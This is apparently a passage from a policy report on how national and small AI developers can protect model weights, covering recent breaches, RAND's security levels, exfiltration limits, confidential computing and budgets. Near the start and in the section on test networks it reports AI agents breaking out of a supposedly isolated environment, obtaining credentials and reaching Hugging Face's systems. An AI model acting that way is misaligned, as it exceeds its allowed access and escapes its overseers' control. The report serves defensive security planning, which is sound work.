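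On 6 October that year, Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. It first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, but on 9 November it said the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed public theft of weights, and this breach is the closest to one since then.

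David doesn't say whether "incomplete" means part of a finished file or all of an unfinished one, or whether the intruder copied anything. Part of a file may still be useful. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities when a model divides its weights among experts, as A.X K1 does.

In a second intrusion at Fireworks, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and used it to reach those machines on 24 October, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). A person familiar with the breach told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A developer that rents space from a host therefore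 also depends on the security of the host's suppliers, which it may never have heard of.

The damage can also spread from the host to its customers' own systems. The coding company Cursor said a storage key it had given Fireworks opened a collection of its coding records. Uber said an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. If a national developer gave its host a similar key to the storage holding its weights, an attacker could steal them without breaking into the developer's own network.

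Two other incidents in 2026 exposed similar weaknesses, though neither involved the theft of weights. In April, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. They could query the model but did not get the weight file. The security specialist David Lindner told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Tampering is the main danger for published models, but a developer that stores an unreleased model on such a site also risks theft.

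### RAND's attackers and attack paths

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. From their answers, it defined five classes of attacker, ranging from amateurs to the most capable states, and identified 38 methods that could help an attacker reach a weight file.

| Group of attack paths | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the developer has not yet patched |
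| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
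| Suppliers | 3 | Infecting code that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or placing a spy as a job candidate |

Strong protection against one group of attacks does not make up for weakness against another. Infected code from suppliers led to Mistral's breach in May, while the first Fireworks intruder used existing credentials. Better passwords would not have stopped the employee who leaked miqu. Some attacks are also cheaper than they sound. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

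The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but disagreed much more about spying, physical intrusion and what the strongest states can do. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, because states use methods that outsiders discover only years later, if ever.

### The five security levels

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

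| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and crude mass attacks | Encrypted weights, logged access, a second login step, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, a search for stray copies, an outside security test |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, two-person approval, staff screening |
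| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on outbound data built into hardware, encrypted computation |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, or special hardware that cannot release the weights |

The attackers in the SL4 row can run such operations more than 100 times a year. A top state can run only a handful of the operations in the SL5 row.

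RAND also asks for independent layers of defence from SL3 upwards, and suggests two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. States may know of several software flaws that nobody has reported, so a developer has to assume that some layers will fail.

RAND did not publish grades for individual laboratories. It said in 2024 that many organisations already used many of the listed measures, especially at the lower levels, but that no one could yet reach SL5. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field most needed. Encrypted computation ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. These results suggest that the field was still not close to the highest levels in 2026, because SL4 depends on encrypted computation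 and one of RAND's two designs for SL5 depends on something very like the hardware module.

For SL4, RAND recommends software that meets level 3 of SLSA, a scheme that certifies how a package was built. This measure has already failed in practice. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that infected packages in the May 2026 attack carried valid level 3 certificates, because the attackers had hijacked the automated system that produced them. RAND had cautioned that SLSA does not rule out tampering with the source code, so developers should treat the certificate as one check among several.

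Staffing may be the hardest requirement for a small developer. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the organisation, whichever is larger, and SL4 calls for about 100 people. Motif has fewer than 30 employees. It could adopt many individual SL3 measures, but it would have to nearly double its staff to meet the whole benchmark.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

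At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of central locations, and employees cannot make further copies. Even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly and instead use one of three kinds of interface.

One way to protect the weights is to allow access to them only through a few approved functions. A customer-facing server accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, researchers can send numbers through the model and get back its results and the corrections needed for training. The security team has to check every function for hidden ways to extract the weights. If a function returns any one chosen weight, a thief could call it billions of times to copy them. A function that lets researchers define their own measure of error could also leak the weights.

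With the second kind, researchers can run any code they like on the machine that holds the weights, but very little data can leave it. The third kind takes place in a room with no outside connections, where researchers can work freely but cannot bring storage devices in or out. RAND suggests limiting the second kind of access to 100 people, the third to 50, and the ability to copy the weights to 20. Some of its experts wanted much lower limits, in the low tens, while others thought limits that low were unnecessary or impractical.

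These rules would disrupt normal research. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so researchers could not use it outside the closed room.

At least two people must approve any change to the code that enforces the rules, and the system must not include an emergency option that skips this step. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, between proposing a change and applying it. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' laptops could propose, approve and apply a change before anyone else saw it.

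Making a full copy, for a new data centre or a customer, requires separate approval from several people, including a senior executive. If Mistral had followed this rule in 2023, it would have had to explicitly approve giving the file to each early customer. It might well have done so, since it wanted those customers, but the process would at least have prompted it to ask who at each customer could read the file.

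### How long a file takes to leave

An attacker with valid credentials may not trigger any alarm, as Uber found. A limit on outbound data doesn't depend on recognising the attacker, because it slows everyone down equally. The calculation is simple:

time = file size / permitted rate

The file size should allow for compression. RAND advises assuming four bits per weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision and a thief could shrink the file before sending it. A model with 519 billion weights, like A.X K1, would then take up about 260 gigabytes, and one with 8 billion, like the version of Apertus that Ticino uses, about 4 gigabytes. RAND gives an outbound limit of 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. For the larger model:

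260,000,000 kilobytes / 400 kilobytes per hour = 650,000 hours ≈ 74 years

RAND also suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. The table compares these limits with an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second.

| Permitted rate | 519 billion weights (260 GB) | 8 billion weights (4 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Office connection, no limit | 35 minutes | 32 seconds |
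| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 5 months | Under 3 days |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 22 years | 4 months |
| 400 KB an hour | 74 years | 14 months |

RAND's examples are for frontier models of a terabyte or more, and they protect a smaller developer much less. An attacker who took over all 50 accounts could remove the 8-billion-weight model over a weekend. RAND also recommends treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is, as a safety margin. On that assumption, 50 accounts could remove the larger model in about 16 days.

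A smaller developer should therefore set its limit as a share of its own file. RAND's example for SL3 is less than 1 per cent of the file a year, so that a complete theft would take a century. That allows 2.6 gigabytes a year for the larger model, which might be workable, but only 40 megabytes for the smaller one. The entire research team would have to share those 40 megabytes, and a few charts and log files would use them up. RAND accepts that such a limit may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The approved functions and the closed room are better suited to small models.

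At SL4 the limit covers every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers, because an intruder could hide pieces of the file in that traffic. RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5 per cent of the file a year and wants the hardware to enforce it, for instance through cables with limited capacity. Suppose a service sends 2,000 answers a day of 4,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token:

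2,000 × 4,000 × 4 bytes × 365 days ≈ 12 gigabytes a year

The limit for the 519-billion-weight model is 13 gigabytes, so a national service with little traffic could barely stay within it. For the 8-billion-weight model it is 200 megabytes, or about 34 such answers a day. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some considered them an excellent and inexpensive defence, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate use. On these figures, both groups could be right, depending on the size of the model and the amount of traffic.

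### Computing on weights the operator cannot read

Encrypting a stored file is routine, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this with a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot inspect.

RAND describes how the sealed area should protect a language model's weights. The sealed area generates the encryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the developer has checked and signed in advance. That code decrypts the weights, computes an answer and sends out only the answer. An administrator with full control of the surrounding computer would see only encrypted data going in and text coming out.

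RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the versions available for those chips did not protect against physical tampering. The tamper-proof module in Gekker and colleagues' ranking goes further. In RAND's version, the weights exist only inside a sealed device that can answer queries and do limited fine-tuning but has no function for releasing them, so even the developer's own staff cannot copy them out.

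This could eventually prevent leaks like that of miqu. A developer could install an encrypted model on a customer's premises, and the customer's employees could use it without ever having a readable file. Until such hardware is common, a developer has to treat every on-site customer as a possible source of a leak.

### Staff and hired attackers

A few people will still be able to change the technical limits. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and, for those who can reach the weights, extensive screening every six months. It also advises teaching staff what to report. In almost 40 per cent of US cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

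Few insiders start out as spies. Recruiters can hide who they work for and adapt their story to the listener, so an employee who thinks AI should be more open may believe they are helping that cause. Recruiters may also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose it. Screening for debts or criminal records would miss someone like the employee who leaked miqu, who seems to have acted out of enthusiasm. Removing that employee's read access to the file would have prevented the leak whatever their motive.

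The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions that US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. In 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its designs. RAND considers weights easier to protect than ideas, partly because an engineer can remember a design but not billions of numbers.

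Developers test their defences by hiring people to attack them. At SL2, an accredited outside firm tries to break in. At SL3, a more skilled team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so that it can imitate an insider. The SL4 team needs experience against foreign intelligence services. The developer also places a harmless program beside the weights that constantly tries to send itself to the internet. If it succeeds, the weights could leave by the same route.

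Gekker and colleagues rank standards for such tests as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells these tests and could profit from the recommendation. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The recommendation also makes sense on its merits, because a buyer without its own experts cannot easily tell a demanding test from a superficial one.

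### Consortia and shared supercomputers

RAND wrote for single companies that control their own staff and machines, but many national programmes don't fit that description. Each member of a consortium has its own administrators, backups and hiring rules. If seven members each have three people who can copy the weights, the total is 21, which exceeds RAND's limit of 20. One member could instead hold the only full copy, and the others could work with it through approved functions. Agreeing on that member may be difficult if each has contributed money and data.

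Public supercomputers are designed to be shared, but SL3 requires the machines that hold weights to have no other, less secure uses, and it excludes machines shared with other organisations. A programme can reserve part of a supercomputer for one training run, encrypt the checkpoints and delete them from shared storage afterwards, but the centre's administrators would normally still be able to reach the weights during the run. That access matters little for Apertus, since its developers intended to publish it anyway, but it is a good reason to train a closed defence model somewhere else.

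South Korea's frontier programme relies partly on private funding, which further complicates security. At SL4, RAND advises vetting investors, who might use their influence to weaken security or gain access. For example, an investor could propose a joint project that gives another company a legitimate reason to connect to the developer's systems. The more private money the programme needs, the harder it will be to turn such investors away.

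### Foreign clouds, chips and security staff

A foreign cloud provider has better guards and more security engineers than most national developers could afford. RAND recommends that small organisations rely on established platforms, and such a provider meets the physical security requirements of the lower levels. At SL3, the developer needs a separate network for sensitive data and machines it shares with no one. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4, although a specially built one might. That service would need to keep the developer's equipment in at least a separate room.

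A government can protect its stored weights by holding its own encryption keys, but this doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Without confidential computing, the cloud operator could still read them, and a foreign government might order it to. The isolated clouds that US companies sell to defence agencies reduce this risk if local staff run them.

US rules may also affect how a developer protects weights abroad. A previous export-control proposal would have required companies to secure models they stored or trained overseas, and an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief urges the government to consider similar requirements. Such rules would probably improve security in foreign data centres, but they would also give the US government more say over how those sites operate.

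A developer that owns its data center still depends on foreign chips. SL4 requires an audit of the code inside every piece of hardware, and RAND singles out network cards and AI chips as especially large gaps. SL5 would limit the developer to hardware that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. A country that relies on Nvidia to fix a driver cannot audit Nvidia's chips or make its own. Confidential computing would hide the weights from a cloud operator, but the developer would still have to trust the company that designed the sealed area that protects them.

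Specialised staff are scarce too. SL3 calls for at least one person who has worked for or against state-level hackers, and SL4 for at least ten. In a small country, most people with that experience probably work for the intelligence services. A developer could borrow them, but that would give its government deep access to its systems, which might worry foreign customers and partners.

If the developer hires a foreign firm instead, the testers will learn where its defences are weak. The developer can reduce that risk by having them attack a replica with worthless weights, while its own employees keep the keys to the real ones. A replica will not reveal every mistake in the real system, such as a forgotten backup or an account that should have been closed, so the developer's own staff still have to look for those.

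## What to pay for first, and what to share with others

A developer with 30 employees could spend its whole budget on RAND's list of measures without finishing it, so it has to choose which to pay for first. The best order depends on whether it publishes its weights, sells a closed specialist model or wants to build a closed frontier model.

Published cost figures are little help, and most of the measures below have no public price. RAND specifies how many security staff its higher security levels require, but not what those levels cost. Gekker and colleagues rank measures by cost-effectiveness, but they count effort and complexity as costs, as well as money.

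### Ordinary security first

Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries short of money to improve the ordinary security of critical infrastructure before paying to train models, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and got into only a few.

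In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt. At that price, attackers have little reason to skip a small developer. The NCSC also found the models fairly easy to detect, so a developer that reads its own logs has a good chance of noticing them, though newer models may be harder to detect.

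Woodward and Rogoyski compare infrastructure security with model training, not cheap protection for weights with expensive protection. But the known break-ins at AI companies also suggest that basic protections should come first. Mistral's intruders came in through infected software, and the first Fireworks intruder used existing credentials. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the director of the Frontier Model Forum, likewise describes many of the important controls for frontier AI, such as access limits and penetration tests, as foundations of all cybersecurity.

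However, people can count only the intrusions they discover, and the most skilled state attackers are the least likely to be discovered. Every developer should buy ordinary security first, but a developer whose model weights a foreign state wants will need more.

### If the weights are public

The finished weights of Apertus and A.X K1 are public, so paying to protect them from theft would waste money. An attacker could still replace the published file with an altered one or steal customers' documents from the logs.

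| Order | Measure | Attacker it stops | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical login keys for everyone who can change or publish files | Criminals with stolen passwords | A careless or dishonest employee |
| 2 | Digital signatures that show whether a file has changed since release | Someone who substitutes an altered model | Users who don't check |
| 3 | Checks on software packages and contributed training data | Criminals who infect code, and contributors who plant poisoned examples | Infected packages with valid certificates |
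| 4 | Early deletion of customers' queries | Thieves looking for confidential documents | Recent queries, and copies held by an outside host |
| 5 | A rehearsed plan for replacing a bad release | None directly, but it limits the damage | Copies that people have already downloaded |

These measures mostly take staff time. Gekker and colleagues rank incident plans third for cost-effectiveness and recommend deciding in advance who has the authority to shut down a service. That decision takes a few meetings, and it is much harder to make during a break-in.

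### If the product is a closed specialist model

A company that sells a shipbuilding model to 30 customers has to protect both the model file and the API. This table puts the file first because a thief would get an exact copy. Intruders have also already broken into AI companies, whereas nobody has publicly documented a campaign to distil a smaller developer's model.

| Order | Measure | Attacker it stops | Remaining risk |
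|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Login keys, prompt updates, weights only on servers, and a search for stray copies | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Insiders and state-backed groups |
| 2 | Verified customers under contract, each with a query limit | Copiers who register many accounts | A genuine customer who copies, or a stolen access key |
| 3 | An API that hides token probabilities and raw reasoning traces | Anyone computing the last layer | Training on the answers |
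| 4 | No readable weight file on customers' machines | Customers' employees, as in the miqu leak | Lost sales to customers who insist on having the file |
| 5 | A yearly break-in test by an outside firm | Hackers who would exploit the same mistakes | Attackers more skilled than the testers |

The third measure is usually a settings change, so the developer can make it on the first day, regardless of its place in the order.

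Going further is hard to justify commercially. If we assume that a security specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the team of two dozen that RAND requires at SL3 would cost $6 million a year. The shipbuilding model in the earlier example was worth $1 million to a rival. A defence model might justify the expense, because a leak could lead to deaths as well as lost sales.

Hidden marks and deliberately altered answers are not on the list because neither helped much in the October 2026 benchmark. A small developer can wait for better versions.

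### If the aim is a closed frontier model

| Order | Measure | Attacker it stops | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first measure in the previous table, from the first day | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Insiders and state-backed groups |
| 2 | A security team, hired before anyone designs the site | Criminals who would exploit flaws in the design | Too few experienced people to hire |
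| 3 | Dedicated machines on a separate network, with hardware limits on outbound data | Intruders with valid credentials | Flaws in foreign chips and network cards |
| 4 | A few central copies, two-person approval and staff screening | Insiders acting alone | Employees who work together |
| 5 | Tests by people who have worked against state hackers | State-backed groups using their standard methods | Top-priority operations by the strongest states |

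RAND's figure for the second measure, about 100 people at SL4, is the only public one. Identity checks and query limits can wait until shortly before the API opens, because outsiders need to query the model to distil it.

The security team comes early because high security is hard to add later. Once the machines are running, it is expensive to move them to a separate room, rewire the network or replace chips that don't support encrypted computation. Screening someone who has already had access to the weights for a year may also be too late.

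Developers also need separate networks for testing. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and the help of national security agencies. South Korea's frontier programme is due to begin in 2027. If it started work on SL4 then, it would finish in 2029 or 2030. If it waited a year to see whether it had a model worth stealing, it would finish a year later, and more of its models would have passed through less secure systems.

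The model may turn out no better than a free one, in which case the money spent on heavy security would be wasted. A developer can limit that loss by paying early only for what is hard to change later, such as the site, the network layout and the type of chip, and by hiring most of the 100 staff once the first results look promising.

### What a share of $3.5 billion would buy

South Korea's 4.7 trillion won consists of 3.9 trillion for 10,000 chips and 0.8 trillion for data, so money for security would have to come from one of those amounts, the private matching funds or another budget. Nam reports that the government has not settled the details.

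The table shows how many chips the programme would give up if the money came from the chip budget, at 390 million won per chip. That price presumably includes the equipment around the chip. The other assumptions are that a training run slows down in proportion to the chips given up, and that each security specialist costs $250,000 a year for five years.

| Share of the total | Amount | Chips given up | Length of a 100-day training run | Specialists for five years |
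|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47 billion won ($35 million) | 121 | 101 days | 28 |
| 5% | 235 billion won ($174 million) | 603 | 106 days | 139 |
| 10% | 470 billion won ($348 million) | 1,205 | 114 days | 278 |

One per cent would pay for RAND's SL3 team and leave about $5 million for equipment. The margin is thin. If specialists cost $400,000 a year, the same money would pay for only 17 of them.

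At 5 per cent, the programme could pay 100 people to work on SL4 and have about $49 million left for the site, the restricted network and outside tests. No public figure shows whether that would be enough. At 10 per cent, it would have $223 million left after paying the same team, but that budget alone could not achieve SL5, which also depends on the intelligence services and on hardware that South Korea doesn't make.

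If South Korea plans to publish the model, even 1 per cent is probably more than it needs. If it plans to keep a model that is better than the free ones, about 5 per cent is a sensible starting point, because SL4 is the lowest level that RAND designed to stop state-backed groups. The government should decide whether to publish the model before it orders the chips.

The government will be a shareholder, so it should also write the security budget into its investment terms. Gekker and colleagues point out that each extra layer of protection costs a company more, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Private partners would therefore tend to spend too little on their own.

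These percentages don't transfer to a small company. The computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million, and 5 per cent of that would pay three specialists for one year. A full SL3 team would cost 40 per cent of that $15 million every year.

### What one developer cannot do alone

Much of the cost of security, like that of training, is the same however many developers use the result. If 20 developers shared a team of two dozen specialists, each would pay $300,000 a year instead of $6 million. The team could run tests, follow new threats and write incident plans for all of them, though each developer would still need someone on its own staff to act on warnings. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* recommends a few core facilities for joint training, with members contributing money or work, and a shared security centre could operate the same way.

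A single developer cannot do some tasks alone, however much it spends. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies deliberately spread their queries over several providers, and that their software automatically switches routes when one provider blocks them. Aggregators, which resell access to many models, also hide details about the user.

Suppose a copier sends 200 queries a day to each of five services, and each service also receives 2,000 honest ones. The copier accounts for 9 per cent of the traffic on every service:

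200 / 2,200 ≈ 9%

If the five developers pooled their traffic, the share would still be 9 per cent:

1,000 / 11,000 ≈ 9%

Pooling would fill a large batch sooner, which helps a detector, but it wouldn't make the copier stand out more. A payment card or network address that appears on all five services would make the copier easier to spot, and the developers can compare those details without showing one another their customers' questions. A developer that sells through an aggregator should also require the aggregator, by contract, to pass on a consistent identifier for each user.

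Intelligence about state attackers is harder to get because much of it is secret. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share it with AI companies and to test the companies' defences using methods that private testers don't have. A Swiss or Korean developer would rely on its own country's agencies, which may know less than US agencies. Its government can ask allies for help, which the developer usually can't do itself.

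### Who can join the existing channels

Companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempted unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation attempts.

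As of June 2026, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The criteria in the Forum's *Membership* do not mention nationality. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and commit to supporting the Forum financially for at least three years. The first condition excludes most national developers, though South Korea's frontier programme, if successful, might meet it.

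A non-member may eventually get some of the information. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* announced a plan to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". No non-US developer is publicly known to have joined the trial. Companies also want clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and a foreign recipient would make the export question harder.

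The agencies' advisory calls for information sharing that includes allied nations, but addresses its three immediate actions to US companies. FDD (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that sharing among US laboratories needs more explicit government oversight to go further. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Foreign developers could end up following its standards without having helped write them.

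Gekker and colleagues propose a dedicated centre for sharing information about AI security, like those that banks and energy companies already have. Meserole would rather build on existing channels because that is faster than creating new institutions. He is probably right about the American companies, which already belong to those channels. Developers that don't belong to them gain nothing from the time saved, so they have a stronger case for a centre of their own.

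Cooperation between governments looks more promising for now. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with its American counterpart to test Kimi K3. A national cyber agency with similar contacts could pass domestic developers warnings that no foreign company would send them directly.

Some help requires no membership. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes common copying methods, such as asking a model to correct someone else's reasoning or explain how it grades answers. It cautions that honest users do the same things. Gekker and colleagues rank a free public collection of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness, and a small team could start one.

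### What protection costs besides money

Spending this much on security could slow down a programme that is already behind. For South Korea the effect would be small, since giving up 5 per cent of the budget would add about six days to a 100-day training run. For Motif, a full SL3 team would take money it needs for its next model. A company that size should stop at ordinary security and publish any model it can't afford to protect.

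Publishing the weights is the cheapest protection against theft because, on the assumptions above, the developer avoids paying $6 million a year for an SL3 team or $25 million for an SL4 team. Keeping them closed is worthwhile only if the model earns at least that much more than an open one would, or gives the state an advantage worth the money.

A developer that keeps its weights private also has to make up for the users it loses. Other organisations have deployed Apertus at least 70 times, and many of them could not have done so if its weights had been private. Outsiders would also be less able to check the model. Sionic AI could compare Solar Open's weights with those of other models only because Upstage had published them. Sionic made a false accusation based on that comparison, but access to the weights also let it find its own mistake. If Upstage had kept the weights private, the public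 would have had to rely on what the company chose to show.

A developer can get some of both benefits by publishing some models and keeping others closed. It might publish a general model, which few people would bother to steal, and keep only the version trained on shipyards' records. The closed version would be cheaper to protect because fewer people need access to it. But someone trying to copy the closed version could start from the published one, as with South Korea's planned cyber model.

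The last objection is that shared defences could make developers more dependent on the United States, which has most of the relevant companies and much of the threat intelligence. Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 and could cut off warnings just as quickly. But losing warnings would do less immediate damage than losing a model, which forces a ministry to stop the work that relied on it. A developer would still have its security controls, its logs and everything it had already learned.

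The dependence becomes more serious if the developer also relies on American companies to monitor its traffic or hold its keys. A national developer can accept warnings from anyone, but it should monitor its own traffic and hold its own keys, even if its staff do this less well at first.
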